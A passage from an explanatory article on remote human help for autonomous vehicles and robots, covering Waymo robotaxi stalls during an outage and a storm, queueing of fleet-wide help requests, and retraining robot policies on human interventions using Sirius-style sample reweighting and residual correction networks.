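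City officials had 63 reports of cars stopped in intersections, according to CBS News. That is few compared with 7,000 successful crossings, even if some cases went unreported. But so many crossings happened in a few hours that even a low rate of trouble was enough to block streets.

CBS News also reports that mobile data service failed and the cars lost contact with their base. More staff would shorten a queue, but a car without a connection cannot receive an answer, so it needs a safe default for when no reply arrives.

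Waymo has since begun to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. In effect, one human judgement replaces separate requests for help from hundreds of cars, so a mistaken judgement could affect all of them. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to the *Cyprus Mail* story.

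After that outage, another problem affected several cars at once. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that they caused traffic jams in a storm because they could not navigate flooded streets, and that Waymo temporarily stopped its service in the city.

Tray robots could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If a supplier ships a batch of racks with loose screws, or a cleaner lays the same new tablecloth under every rack, a whole fleet may call for help within minutes. Nobody could foresee this from the average number of alarms per day. Support software could group calls with the same stopping point and show them to one person as a single problem. It could also raise $c$ in the decision rule as the queue grows, so that robots in a safe position wait and those blocking something get help first.

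### Retraining on interventions

Each intervention leaves a record of what the robot did wrong and what a person did instead. In Sirius, Liu and colleagues divide the recordings into demonstrations, unassisted robot actions, human interventions and the robot's actions just before each intervention. They then weight each sample by

$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)},$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of the data in category $c$ and $P^*(c)$ is the share it should have in training. Interventions get half the total weight, because they show how to handle difficult situations. The 15 actions before each intervention, about 2 seconds' worth, get none, because they probably contain the mistake.

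Suppose the data consist of 20% demonstrations, 65% unassisted actions, 10% interventions and 5% actions just before interventions. Reweighting raises the interventions to 50%, reduces the actions just before them to zero and keeps the demonstrations at 20%, which leaves 30% for the unassisted actions. Each intervention sample therefore counts five times, and each unassisted sample counts 0.46 times.

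After three rounds of work and retraining, this approach outperformed earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots, and people had to intervene less each round. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping only 500 recorded runs, discarding those with the fewest interventions first. This worked at least as well as keeping all the runs, which numbered more than 3,000 for one task. Each task's experiment had only one operator, so the results partly reflect that person's skill and caution.

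The weighting could make a policy back off too often in the earlier screw example, where 120 demonstrations pair the halfway view with "push" and 20 pair it with "back off". If those 20 are interventions and get half the total weight, a policy that sees only single images and samples from the recorded actions would back off about half the time, even on clean runners. Sirius's own policy has a memory and receives joint readings, so it has a better chance of telling a jam from a normal insertion.

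Slow operator reactions are another problem. If the operator takes 10 seconds to notice the jam, the method discards the last 2 seconds of pushing and keeps the other 8 as acceptable behaviour. Engineers could avoid this by using the joint torques to find the moment of contact and discarding everything after it.

Yuan and colleagues leave the original policy unchanged and train a small network on the difference between the person's corrections and the policy's actions. Another network determines when to apply the correction, and the robot applies the correction to only half of its proposed movements so that it keeps its old skills. On the two real tasks, this raised success with ambiguous instructions by a further 15 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues then recalibrate the system, because the new policy proposes different movements.

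When someone removes the screw by hand, there are no robot actions for the policy to imitate. The run can still improve the detector, because it records a real jam with a known cause and time of contact. Engineers can also add it to the labelled failures they use to calibrate the alarm threshold.
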